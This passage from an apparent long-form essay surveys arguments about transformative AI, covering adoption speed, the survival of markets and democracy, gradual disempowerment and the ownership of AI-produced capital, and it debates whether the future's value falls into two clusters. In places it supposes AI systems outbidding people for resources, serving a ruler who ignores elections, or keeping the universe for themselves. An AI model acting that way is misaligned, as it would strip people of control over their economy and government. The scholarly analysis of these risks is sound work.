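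Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by asking how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours are the right measure, because a government official could decide a tariff policy in a single session with a chatbot.

Programming has changed fastest. In 2025, the head of Microsoft said that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This rapid adoption counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. But the company also reported that its progress in AI had not sped up significantly and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which fits their claim that new capabilities take time to have an effect. The delay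 may be ending, though. In a November interview reported by The News International, Google DeepMind's chief said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The AI Futures Project thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies need little outside permission to use their own models for research. Armed forces have also adopted AI quickly. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes a targeting system that helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Slow adoption in hospitals won't protect elections if armies and security services adopt AI first.

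One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions now looks doubtful. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because human performance in both is already near the limit. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation isn't a very strong test of persuading people against their interests, since people often give willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point about earlier experiments. But the result makes it hard to believe that trained persuaders were close to the limit.

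The AI Futures Project similarly argues that self-driving cars needed two decades partly because today's AI learns inefficiently, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months. Better AI could therefore shorten such waits. The evidence since 2024 still supports slow change in hospitals and factories, but it gives much less support to the hope that every important use of AI will spread slowly.

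### Why markets and votes might still work

Goldstein and Salib take the standard reasons for having markets and democracy and ask whether each would still apply in a world with transformative AI and space settlement. Their argument doesn't depend on slow adoption.

Markets gather information that nobody could write down. A renter may not know what she would give up for a shorter commute until she sees the rents. A superintelligent planner could process far more data than any ministry, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could discover such preferences without offering people real choices at real prices. Markets also allocate goods well. In theory, a competitive market without failures such as monopoly or pollution reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so even a perfect planner couldn't make everyone better off. AI might reduce those failures by making contracts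 cheaper to check and pollution easier to measure. Markets also reward innovation, because firms that find better methods take customers from those that don't.

They use the same reasoning against the worry that whoever first claims the resources of space will own them for good. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners sell, rivals invent substitutes, and governments can break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

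However, the theorem about markets applies regardless of who owns what at the start. If AIs owned everything and people could gain only at the AIs' expense, the outcome would still count as efficient. Goldstein and Salib rely on democratic governments to tax and redistribute, so the human share depends mostly on whether democracy keeps working.

They give five reasons to value democracy. The first, that pooling many voters' judgements leads to better decisions, may matter less once AI makes accurate predictions for everyone. The second is that democracy gives leaders a reason to provide public goods. A dictator can stay in power by enriching a few generals, but a leader who needs votes from half the electorate can't afford to pay each voter separately, so roads and schools become the cheapest way to win support.

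The third reason is that democracy makes promises believable. A rich elite that fears a revolution might offer to share its wealth, but the poor know it could withdraw the offer once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise hard to break, which addresses the same commitment problem that Fearon found between states. The remaining two reasons, which may grow stronger in a stranger future, are that elections let people remove a failing government even if they don't know which policy is best, and that they let groups with different values compromise without fighting.

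Goldstein and Salib recognise that AI could defeat the argument about promises by making revolution impossible. They reply that new technology may also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that AIs with goals of their own might demand redistribution from human rulers. Neither reply is very comforting. If citizens kept their influence because any of them could build a terrible weapon, democracy would survive, but with a constant risk of catastrophe. AIs that bargained with a government would be bargaining for themselves, and might have no reason to ask for anything on our behalf.

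Showing that institutions are good also doesn't show that they will last, since a well-governed country can still lose a war or suffer a coup. Goldstein and Salib partly address this by arguing that regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all make it hard for one organisation to dominate the rest. They point out that permanent lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe it, requires an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which has never existed. They see no obvious way for AGI developed in a liberal democracy to lead to one. Those who expect a decisive strategic advantage think that superintelligence itself would make such dominance possible.

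### Voters who can copy themselves

Goldstein and Salib think markets could absorb AIs fairly easily once AIs had legal rights and duties. Elections would be harder to adapt because AIs are cheap to copy. If each AI had one vote, anyone who could afford to run 51 million copies of one AI would win every election in a country with 50 million human voters.

Goldstein and Salib suggest several ways to prevent this. The law could deny a vote to an AI that merely carries out its owner's wishes, since the owner already has one. AIs with their own preferences could vote, but the law could limit their combined votes to a fixed fraction of the total. It could also restrict copying, or require that each new copy differ at random in its political views. Most of these rules would have to be in the constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them. Precedents include the United States Senate,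 which gives small states more weight than their populations would, and the Bill of Rights, which puts some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking.

Such rules would protect the human share of votes, but AIs might still influence politics by advising candidates, drafting laws and talking to voters every day. The rules would also have to hold when AIs might do most of the work and own much of the wealth, which is when AIs would have the most reason to want them changed.

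### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question an assumption behind both versions of the persistence view. They agree that markets and governments mostly serve people today, but they attribute this less to voting and consumer choice than to institutions always having needed people. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, giving workers money to spend and firms a reason to make what workers want. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

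If AI takes over these roles, the pressure to look after people weakens, even if no AI ever seeks power. A firm automates because its competitors do, and an army because its enemies do, so no single decision looks like giving up control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative form of disempowerment, in which people remain rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces and what the state does. Elections might continue while politicians depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In the absolute form, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

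One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But citizens would then rely on the state for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this would give the state economic power over citizens just as they lost their own economic power over it.

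*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption. A society that saw its citizens losing influence might instead stop automating, or keep some jobs for people by law. It would then be poorer and perhaps militarily weaker than countries that continued, so this option depends on international agreement or on the losses being small.

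Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument from the incentives of companies and governments. They expect a large firm to stop hiring junior staff first, because AI does the simplest tasks more cheaply. As AI improves, the firm lays off employees from the bottom up, until perhaps only the executives remain. Governments then get their revenue from AI companies rather than from workers, and lose a reason to pay for education and health. Even if parents still want human teachers for their children, somebody has to pay the teachers' salaries. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, adds that the main concern is society as a whole having less reason to care about anyone, rather than inequality between people.

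Weapons provide a historical parallel. Because bronze was scarce, the small elite who could afford bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield and the state. Iron made it possible to arm many ordinary men. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that power then became less concentrated and inequality fell. On this reasoning, the political effect of AI depends partly on whether it stays expensive and scarce, like bronze, or becomes cheap enough for almost everyone to use independently.

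### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and many treat their people badly. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, as the sultan expanded public services. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Oman's people received a share of the wealth without democratic elections, so the human share doesn't always depend on the form of government.

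Drago and Laine cite research that found rulers in states like Oman are generous because they fear revolt. They expect AI to remove that fear, since a government with automated surveillance and cheap drones could identify and defeat almost any uprising. They draw more hope from Norway, where a fund built on oil income holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil. One study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

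That finding supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, which is about AI that arrives in countries with working democracies. They also argue that the theory of rentier states doesn't fit AI. The original theory concerns money that comes from abroad and only a few citizens help to earn. AI profits would come largely from domestic companies, whose owners could refuse to pay tax or threaten to stop production. If ownership were widespread, the state would depend on many citizens. If one company owned all the AI, a politician could win an election by promising to tax or seize it and share the proceeds. As long as people received enough of the money, they would remain the economy's main customers.

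This reply is weak because it assumes that politicians would still have to win elections. A president who loses an election today leaves office partly because soldiers, police officers and officials would not obey someone who stayed on illegally. If AI systems did those jobs, a president who controlled them could ignore the result with the support of far fewer people. How the state raises its money would then matter less than who controls the AI systems. Norway's example can't settle whether elections would survive under those conditions, because its government has always needed Norwegians to staff its army, courts and tax offices.

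Existing welfare states provide better evidence that people can be economically unnecessary and still do well. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country supports many people whose labour has little market value, including the disabled and the elderly. Such transfers can be self-sustaining. Each rich citizen pays taxes because a legal system funded by the others' taxes would force him to if he refused. But pensioners can vote, many have children in work, and most voters hope to grow old themselves. It is less clear that transfers would survive if nearly everyone received them and almost nobody was needed to produce the wealth.

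Trammell and Ho discuss ways to give people a stronger guarantee than a monthly payment. A public fund could own shares in companies on everyone's behalf, or citizens could own the shares directly and vote on how the companies behave. In the most extreme version, each citizen would get a switch that could shut down a piece of valuable equipment, to replace the power to strike that workers would lose if machines did all the work. They admit that this could be very dangerous if done badly.

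### How people could keep their property and lose the economy

Suppose none of this goes wrong and courts always uphold property rights. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which AIs respect human property, and people and AIs both accumulate capital. The human share of capital then depends on how quickly people's and AIs' holdings grow.

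Suppose people own everything at the start, their assets grow by 5% a year, and the economy's total assets grow by 20% a year. AIs own whatever people don't. Each year the human share is multiplied by 1.05/1.20, or 0.875, so it halves about every five years.

| Years | Human assets | All assets | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 26% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 38 | 7% |
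| 35 | 5.5 | 591 | 0.9% |

After 35 years, people are more than five times as rich as when they started, but they own less than 1% of the economy, even though nobody has stolen anything from them. Whether this is a good outcome depends on whether the scale measures comfort or control. A person with five times today's wealth might be happy with it, unless AIs also wanted something scarce, such as land, and could offer a hundred times as much for it.

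AIs' wealth could grow faster than people's even if both earned the same return. If assets earned 20% a year and people spent three-quarters of that income, their wealth would grow by 5% a year. The wealth of AIs that reinvested all their income would grow by 20% and eventually overtake it. People who also reinvested everything would keep their share, but they would need some other income to live on.

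A tax could stop people's share of wealth from shrinking. Suppose people and AIs each own 50 units out of 100. A year later, people have 52.5 and AIs have 67.5, so restoring an even split means transferring 7.5 units, or 11% of everything AIs own. The government would have to do this every year. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) answer a similar objection to their proposal for AI-run companies by saying that the state can tax the companies' assets and redistribute the money. The reply is correct, but it again requires a state that still acts for people and is strong enough to collect the tax.

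Foreign ownership is a milder version of the same problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models foreign companies that earn profits in an automated country and reinvest them there untaxed. They end up owning close to 70% of its capital, or about 80% if they can raise their prices until their profits reach a quarter of the country's output. Taxes on digital services and on payments sent abroad reduce that 80% share to a little over 40%. The model's main lesson is that a government should track who owns the capital as well as how much tax it collects, because tax revenue can look healthy while ownership moves abroad.

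### Who would own the machines

In 2025 and 2026, economists and writers on AI argued over whether people's existing wealth would still matter after AGI. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, assume that it would, and that a few people would end up with nearly all of it. Until now, capital has needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more equipment, each piece earns less and wages rise. Robots that can do any job would remove the need for workers, so nearly all income would go to owners, and those who started out rich and saved the most would pull further ahead.

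Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The figure for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

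Trammell and Patel think that democracies could correct this with a steep tax on capital, ideally an international one. Redistribution would be easier than today in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But capital can leave a country that taxes it heavily. Suppose an investor starts with equal holdings in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At returns of 5% a year, the investor would have twice as much there as in the other country after about a decade. At returns of 100%, this would take a year or less. On whether democracy itself would survive, Trammell and Patel argue that people don't have to be useful to have power, because the ability to disrupt or destroy can also give them a say.

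Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, saw a contradiction in the prediction that a few people will peacefully own all the robots, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He doubted that today's property laws would still bind an AI powerful enough to do everything, and thought a catastrophe caused by AI was more likely. He also expected people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of the population.

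Commenters on the essay *On Owning Galaxies* disagree in a similar way. One argues that an AI trained to follow its company's published rules would keep obeying national law, and that the politicians and investors in charge would have every reason to preserve money and property. Another replies that new technologies often let new elites displace old ones, as industrialists displaced aristocrats, so a committee that controlled the AI might soon stop caring about shareholders. A third asks why a superintelligence would give the universe to its makers when it could keep it. The first commenter agrees that shares will be worthless if AI is misaligned.

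Property rights might survive even among AIs that care nothing for people. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), the host summarises Assadi's argument that property rights are a stable and extremely useful way to coordinate, so very capable AIs would want some version of them. If each AI's property were safe only because all the AIs respected a general rule, seizing human property might weaken that rule. AIs would then have a selfish reason to leave people's property alone, unless they could agree on a rule that excluded people.

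### Workers, socialists and colonised peoples

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* offers historical evidence that property is hard to abolish. The Soviet Union accepted limited property rights after trying to do without them. China's government still calls itself communist, but energetic capitalism has returned there alongside large public ownership. The Nordic social democrats gave up their Marxist plans before they took power. In the 1970s, Cambodia made perhaps the most sustained attempt to abolish property, with disastrous results. But these societies needed people to grow food and run factories, and people produced more when they could keep some of what they made. If machines did this work, that reason to protect human owners might disappear.

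Evidence from industrialisation has the same limitation. Goldstein and Salib point out that, contrary to Marx's forecast, wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower and political power is more widely spread. Nobody in the 19th century could have guessed that the equivalent of a coal miner would now be an ultrasound technician. But throughout that period employers needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed soldiers. The record therefore fits both the idea that liberal institutions correct their own failures and the idea that they serve whoever they can't do without.

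Indigenous peoples under colonial rule are closer to a case in which a stronger society didn't need the weaker one's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous cultures of North America, many of which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than ever, yet have little influence within the countries around them. In the United States, courts and land markets kept operating while Native Americans lost their land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but in 1838 the federal government forced most of the Cherokee to leave. From 1887, Congress divided much of the remaining tribal land into private plots. By 1934, Native Americans had lost about two-thirds of the land they had held in 1887, partly through legal sales.

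Settlers respected property rights among themselves, and this system worked well for them while excluding the people who were there first. This is a serious problem for the hope that AIs would protect human property because they valued their own.

The comparison is limited because the Cherokee faced a state whose laws they hadn't written and whose elections they couldn't vote in. People today control the legislatures and courts and own nearly everything. If they can use that position to set binding rules for AI before they lose it, industrialisation may be the better comparison. The colonial cases become more relevant if AIs, or the few people who command them, no longer need everyone else before those rules are in place.

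## Whether the value of the future falls into two clusters

If people set rules for AI while they still can, they might keep a lasting share of the world's resources, perhaps a third. That would be a compromise in terms of ownership, but people who agree on every fact about such a world can still disagree over whether it is close to the best possible future, close to worthless or somewhere in the middle.

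*Beyond Existential Risk* states the two-peaks claim most exactly, under the name Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that the difference "human-originating intelligent life" makes to the value of the universe has a distribution over possible futures that is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". If Dichotomy is true, this difference has a substantial probability of being near zero, a substantial probability of being high, and very little probability of falling in between, whatever anyone does.

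"Human-originating" life includes any AIs we build, so a future in which AIs replace people could belong to either cluster. The clause about actions makes Dichotomy a much stronger claim than a two-peaked forecast. Suppose someone expects AI to bring triumph or disaster on the present course, but thinks a treaty could secure a lasting compromise worth half as much as the best future. Her forecast has two peaks, but she must reject Dichotomy because the treaty would move the outcome between the two clusters.

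If Dichotomy is true, the only way to improve the far future is to make existential catastrophe less likely. Bostrom suggested the idea in an e-mail that the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) published with his essay *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk helps most when "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and one very bad. If many equally plausible scenarios differ only by degrees, the concept is less useful and we need a more complicated calculation.

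He gave two reasons the condition might hold. Extinction is all-or-nothing, and many good-enough civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. But he allowed that some factors, such as people's values around the world and how well they coordinate, might vary by degrees and change the long-run outcome by degrees.

### Whether good societies become the best ones

Bostrom's second reason is, in effect, that civilisations would tend towards the best future from a wide range of starting points. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might be sure to end up with 90% of it.

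Some people expect the value of the future to fall into two clusters because of how the very rich might spend their money. Suppose a woman's enjoyment grows with the logarithm of what she spends on herself, so that after *x* dollars the next one adds 1/*x*. A dollar spent on doing good always adds one millionth. She spends her first $1 million on herself, because each of those dollars adds more that way, and everything above it on doing good. With $100,000 she gives nothing, but with $1 billion she gives 99.9%. In a rich enough future, people with even a faint wish to do good would spend nearly all their resources on it.

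MacAskill and Assadi reply that the calculation works for anything people want without limit, such as ever more temples to their god or ever more star systems to collect. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, together they can use up any amount of wealth. Power also doesn't make people good. A permanent dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

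Beckstead notes that chance decisions can also last. A particular group of men wrote the United States Constitution, which could easily have been different and is now hard to change.

For very different minds to converge on the best future, something would have to lead them all toward it, such as moral arguments that persuade anyone who understands them. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series as *No Easy Eutopia*, says that whatever led people there might also work on AIs and aliens. It argues that humans are less likely to converge with one another while AIs do not, because shared human preferences seem too weak to lead everyone to the same narrow target.

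This weakens the usual link between who runs the future and how good it is. A future run by AIs might also turn out well if moral arguments persuade every kind of mind, and a future run by people could still miss most of its potential value if those arguments persuade nobody.

### Whether value has a ceiling

Dichotomy could also hold if value has a ceiling low enough that almost any surviving civilisation would come close to it. For example, value could be the tanh of everyone's total wellbeing, a function that rises steeply from zero and then flattens out as it approaches 1.

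A thought experiment makes it seem natural that the value of the future has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future they call Common-sense utopia, in which 100 billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Their intuition is that we shouldn't give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, no matter how good the better one is.

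But only a narrow range of ceilings would support Dichotomy. If the ceiling is too high, surviving civilisations will end up at many different levels of value below it, and if it is too low, the present world is already near it and the future can't be much better.

The ceiling's effect also depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a trillion other civilisations, everything we ever do will cover so little of the curve that our part is practically straight. The value we add is then proportional to the resources we use well, and the ceiling no longer bunches futures together. A universal ceiling would also make the right choice today depend on how well life went in ancient societies, which seems absurd.

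A ceiling on the difference that humanity makes avoids these two problems. It has others, which show up once we consider very bad futures.

### Whether the best use of resources is far better than the rest

Dichotomy could also be true without convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If valorium is a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to produce, a civilisation that makes none scores about 0.001, compared with 1 for a civilisation that makes only valorium.

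This premise should be judged by what future people are likely to do. It is a bad argument to say that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because nearly all of them also fail to be a working car, and people still make cars. The evidence on what future people are likely to do is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

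We can also ask which of two ten-year periods people would choose. The first is as good throughout as the best moments of their lives so far. The second starts with three days of the best experience possible for any being, and the rest is no better than being unconscious. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human one.

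This test may only reflect a lack of imagination. Evolution involved no selection pressure to make great joy as easy to produce as great pain, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a minute by dying but can gain nothing comparable in a minute. Minds designed differently might be capable of much greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the premise, and argue that Dichotomy would probably fail even if the premise were true.

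### What happens when groups divide the resources

Suppose several groups share all the resources, and those who produce valorium hold 30%. If every other use of resources is worth a thousandth as much, the future achieves 30.07% of the maximum value. An enormous gap in value between good and poor uses therefore doesn't produce an extreme outcome if both kinds of use coexist.

How good that compromise is still depends on how value is measured. The table compares a linear measure, in which value is proportional to *s*, the share of resources used well, with the bounded measure tanh(5*s*). Both measures give all other uses zero value.

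| Share used well | Linear measure | Bounded measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A 30% share is a middling result on the first measure but close to the best possible on the second, which is bounded. Someone who accepts the bounded measure can believe both that a compromise between people and AIs would last and that the value of the future falls into two clusters, because most compromises would be in the upper cluster.

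On the linear measure, the shape of the forecast depends on how many groups control resources. If each group has a 30% chance of using its resources well, the forecast for a single ruler with a decisive strategic advantage has two peaks, one at 1 and a larger one near zero. With 100 equal groups choosing independently, about 95% of outcomes would lie between 0.21 and 0.39.

If we add a substantial chance of extinction, the forecast for the 100 groups has two peaks again, one at zero and one around 0.30. But people could improve the future without preventing a catastrophe, by moving the upper peak. If better education or more open debate raised each group's chance from 30% to 35%, that peak would move to 0.35. MacAskill and Assadi think the balance between groups when space settlement begins could make a lasting difference of this kind.

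### What uncertainty does to the peaks

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how much better the best uses of resources are. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty usually fills in the gap between the clusters. Suppose you give equal weight to two theories. One puts 45% of the probability near zero, 45% near the maximum and 10% in between. The other puts 10% at each end and 80% in between. Your overall forecast then has 45% in between, so it is hardly bimodal.

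Uncertainty can also create peaks, as it did for the forecaster who didn't know whether alignment was easy. She considered two cases, each of which led to a single score, and the scores were far apart. Averaging across theories fills the gap between peaks only if at least one theory puts a lot of probability there.

The shape of the combined forecast also depends on whether the theories agree on how much is at stake. Suppose the best futures on the two-peaked theory are a thousand times as good as the best on the other theory. On a common scale with a maximum of 1, everything in the other theory then lies within a thousandth of zero. The combined forecast has two peaks again, with 72.5% of its probability near zero, 22.5% near the maximum and 5% in between.

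MacAskill and Assadi accept that some ways of comparing moral theories give this result when the two-peaked theory is the one about valorium. They object that the reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a theory should get more influence because the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest according to it, then a theory on which they are ten billion times better should get even more. Unless the theories' probabilities fall as fast as their stakes rise, the most extreme theory always dominates, and the expected value of the future is infinite. This is a good reason to distrust the method, but philosophers have not agreed on a better method.

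### A paradise that scores almost nothing

*No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a scale on which extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. A future is "best feasible" if only one in 10,000 of the ways things could go would be better. Scores in between are defined by gambles between these two outcomes. A future scores 0.5 if a guarantee of it is as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

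Common-sense utopia seems to do well on this test. The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) reports that its authors' intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. That would put its value above 0.1.

They conclude that the intuition is mistaken. If value is proportional to the resources used well, the size of a civilisation matters more than almost anything else about it. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A common-sense utopia, which would use around one star out of roughly 10^22, would achieve far less.

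A world in which AI has cured disease and made everyone prosperous is an extreme success by ordinary standards, but on the linear scale it can be worth barely more than extinction. Suppose the AI in that world left people the solar system and used every other star for something worthless. Even if they agreed on every fact, a doctor might call this the best thing that ever happened, while someone using the linear scale would call it an existential catastrophe because almost all of humanity's potential would be gone.

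The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* explains that such a world, despite its low score, would contain real joy and freedom, which could far exceed all the good in history so far.

A linear scale can also make almost any forecast look extreme. In a discussion of *How binary is longterm value?* (Grilo, 2022), William Kiely expects the highest yearly output in the next billion years to be either around 10^42 trillion dollars or below 10^15 trillion, and doubts that anyone can make a plausible forecast that isn't roughly binary. Grilo replies with a forecast that has a single smooth peak on a logarithmic scale, with a median near 10^15 trillion and a 5% chance of more than 10^42 trillion. But on a linear scale, this forecast also puts almost no probability in the middle, with about 94% below a tenth of 10^42 trillion and less than 1% between a tenth and the full amount.

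Even a very large future could lose most of its possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that value may be the product of several factors, such as how well people treat digital beings, how many people there are and whether they understand what makes a life go well. One low score would then make the total low. Six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03. About 92% of futures score below 0.1, and fewer than one in a thousand score above 0.5.

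This distribution has one peak, at the bottom. The fragility of the future is therefore a reason to expect low scores, but Dichotomy also requires an upper cluster, which would form only if something made the factors go right together. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft. Hardly any way of shaping metal produces a machine that flies, but flight is common because engineers aimed for it. A society that tried hard to work out what was best might similarly get all five factors right.

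In the discussion of the summary, Carl Shulman argues that if many factors really are independent, improving one leaves most of the others wrong, so the future is still very far from the best. He thinks there is more to gain in worlds where better thinking and bargaining put everything right, provided that nothing such as a whimsical permanent dictator disrupts them. MacAskill answers that this depends on the number of factors. He agrees if there are a hundred, but if there are only five, society might already have four right.

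### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures would be worse than extinction and have a value below zero. MacAskill and Assadi describe one, Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system go to supporting vast numbers of beings who live long lives of excruciating pain. Dichotomy leaves out such futures, since both of its clusters are at or above zero.

It is hard to say how likely they are. Beings who could end their own lives would presumably not go on living in torment, which should limit the number of such lives. But farm animals have no such choice, and digital beings might not either. *No Easy Eutopia* notes that tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, and suggests that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

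Futures that contain suffering complicate the view that value has a low ceiling. Making a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better, but making a hell ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse. Value may therefore have an upper limit but no lower one, in which case its distribution has what Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls a long negative tail. A compromise could then be worse than extinction, which has a value of 0. Suppose value is tanh(5*g*) − 5*b*, where *g* is the share of resources used well and *b* is the share used to cause suffering. If 30% is used well and 20% causes suffering, the total is 0.91 − 1.00, or −0.09. The linear measure, *g* − *b*, gives 0.10.

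In the most extreme case, where the ceiling is near Common-sense utopia, human survival would be bad in expectation. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach, so filling them all with suffering would be at least 10^22 times as bad as utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that would outweigh everything else. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a reason to doubt that a low ceiling can support Dichotomy.

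MacAskill and Moorhouse test the same problem with two options. The cautious option has a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table scores both options using MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrative values, assuming dystopia is the worst feasible future.

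| Option | No limits on value | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

The probabilities are the same in every column. If value has no limits, the ambitious option is twelve times as good as the cautious one. If value has both a ceiling and a floor, the ambitious option is somewhat worse than the cautious one. If value has only a ceiling, the ambitious option has a negative value hundreds of times as large as the positive value of the best future.

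MacAskill and Moorhouse find only one narrow kind of moral view on which a great future is easy to reach. Such a view must put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, and it must subtract all the bad from all the good before applying that ceiling. If the view limits good and bad separately, one star system of suffering among 10^22 happy ones could keep the future's score below half.

Subtracting first also has an odd result. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly offset by a larger number of happy ones, the total would be zero, and adding a utopia around one more star would make the whole future count as great. But ranking Common-sense utopia barely above extinction is strange too. Someone more confident in their judgment of that utopia than in arithmetic on a million galaxies could reasonably keep the easier standard.

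### Two defences of the middle ground

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to MacAskill and Assadi on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers their version of Dichotomy implausibly strong and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. A weaker version seems more likely, in which most possible lock-ins that would move us away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes. In his e-mail, Bostrom similarly counted permanent confinement to a radically worse state as one.

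Part of this is a matter of definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed defining existential risk to cover any event that destroys a large part of the future's expected value. But the claim about *most* lock-ins could be false.

In the five-factor model, if a dictator permanently fixed all five factors at random, the future would have less than a tenth of its maximum possible value about 92% of the time. If a treaty fixed one factor at random and the other four went perfectly, the value would be that low only 10% of the time. Cotton-Barratt's version of the two-cluster claim is therefore more convincing for a takeover of everything than for a flawed law about something like who owns the asteroids. Cotton-Barratt also accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one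 that doesn't.

The undated essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* argues against expecting two strong peaks in the distribution of the future's value. Its writer expects the future to be more like the present, a compromise among many parties, including individual people. In the writer's view, weaker AIs would make the world more resilient before any system could permanently disempower humanity. The writer adds that an AI might be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at much else, and that trade with AIs may be easier than people suppose.

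The remaining reason makes both clusters less likely. The writer thinks alignment may well be fairly easy, which would make ruin less likely, but doubts that humanity would then take up the hugely ambitious moral project that a near-perfect future might require. People with obedient AIs might keep wanting roughly what they want now.

The essay gives no probabilities for these claims and doesn't settle how to measure future value. If its writer is right about the compromise, and people end up using 30% of all reachable resources well, the outcome is middling on a linear scale but near the top of a bounded one. If the parties instead share only the solar system and leave other star systems empty, the outcome is barely above zero on the linear scale, even if everyone lives very well.

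## What forecasts, surveys and prices say about the range of outcomes

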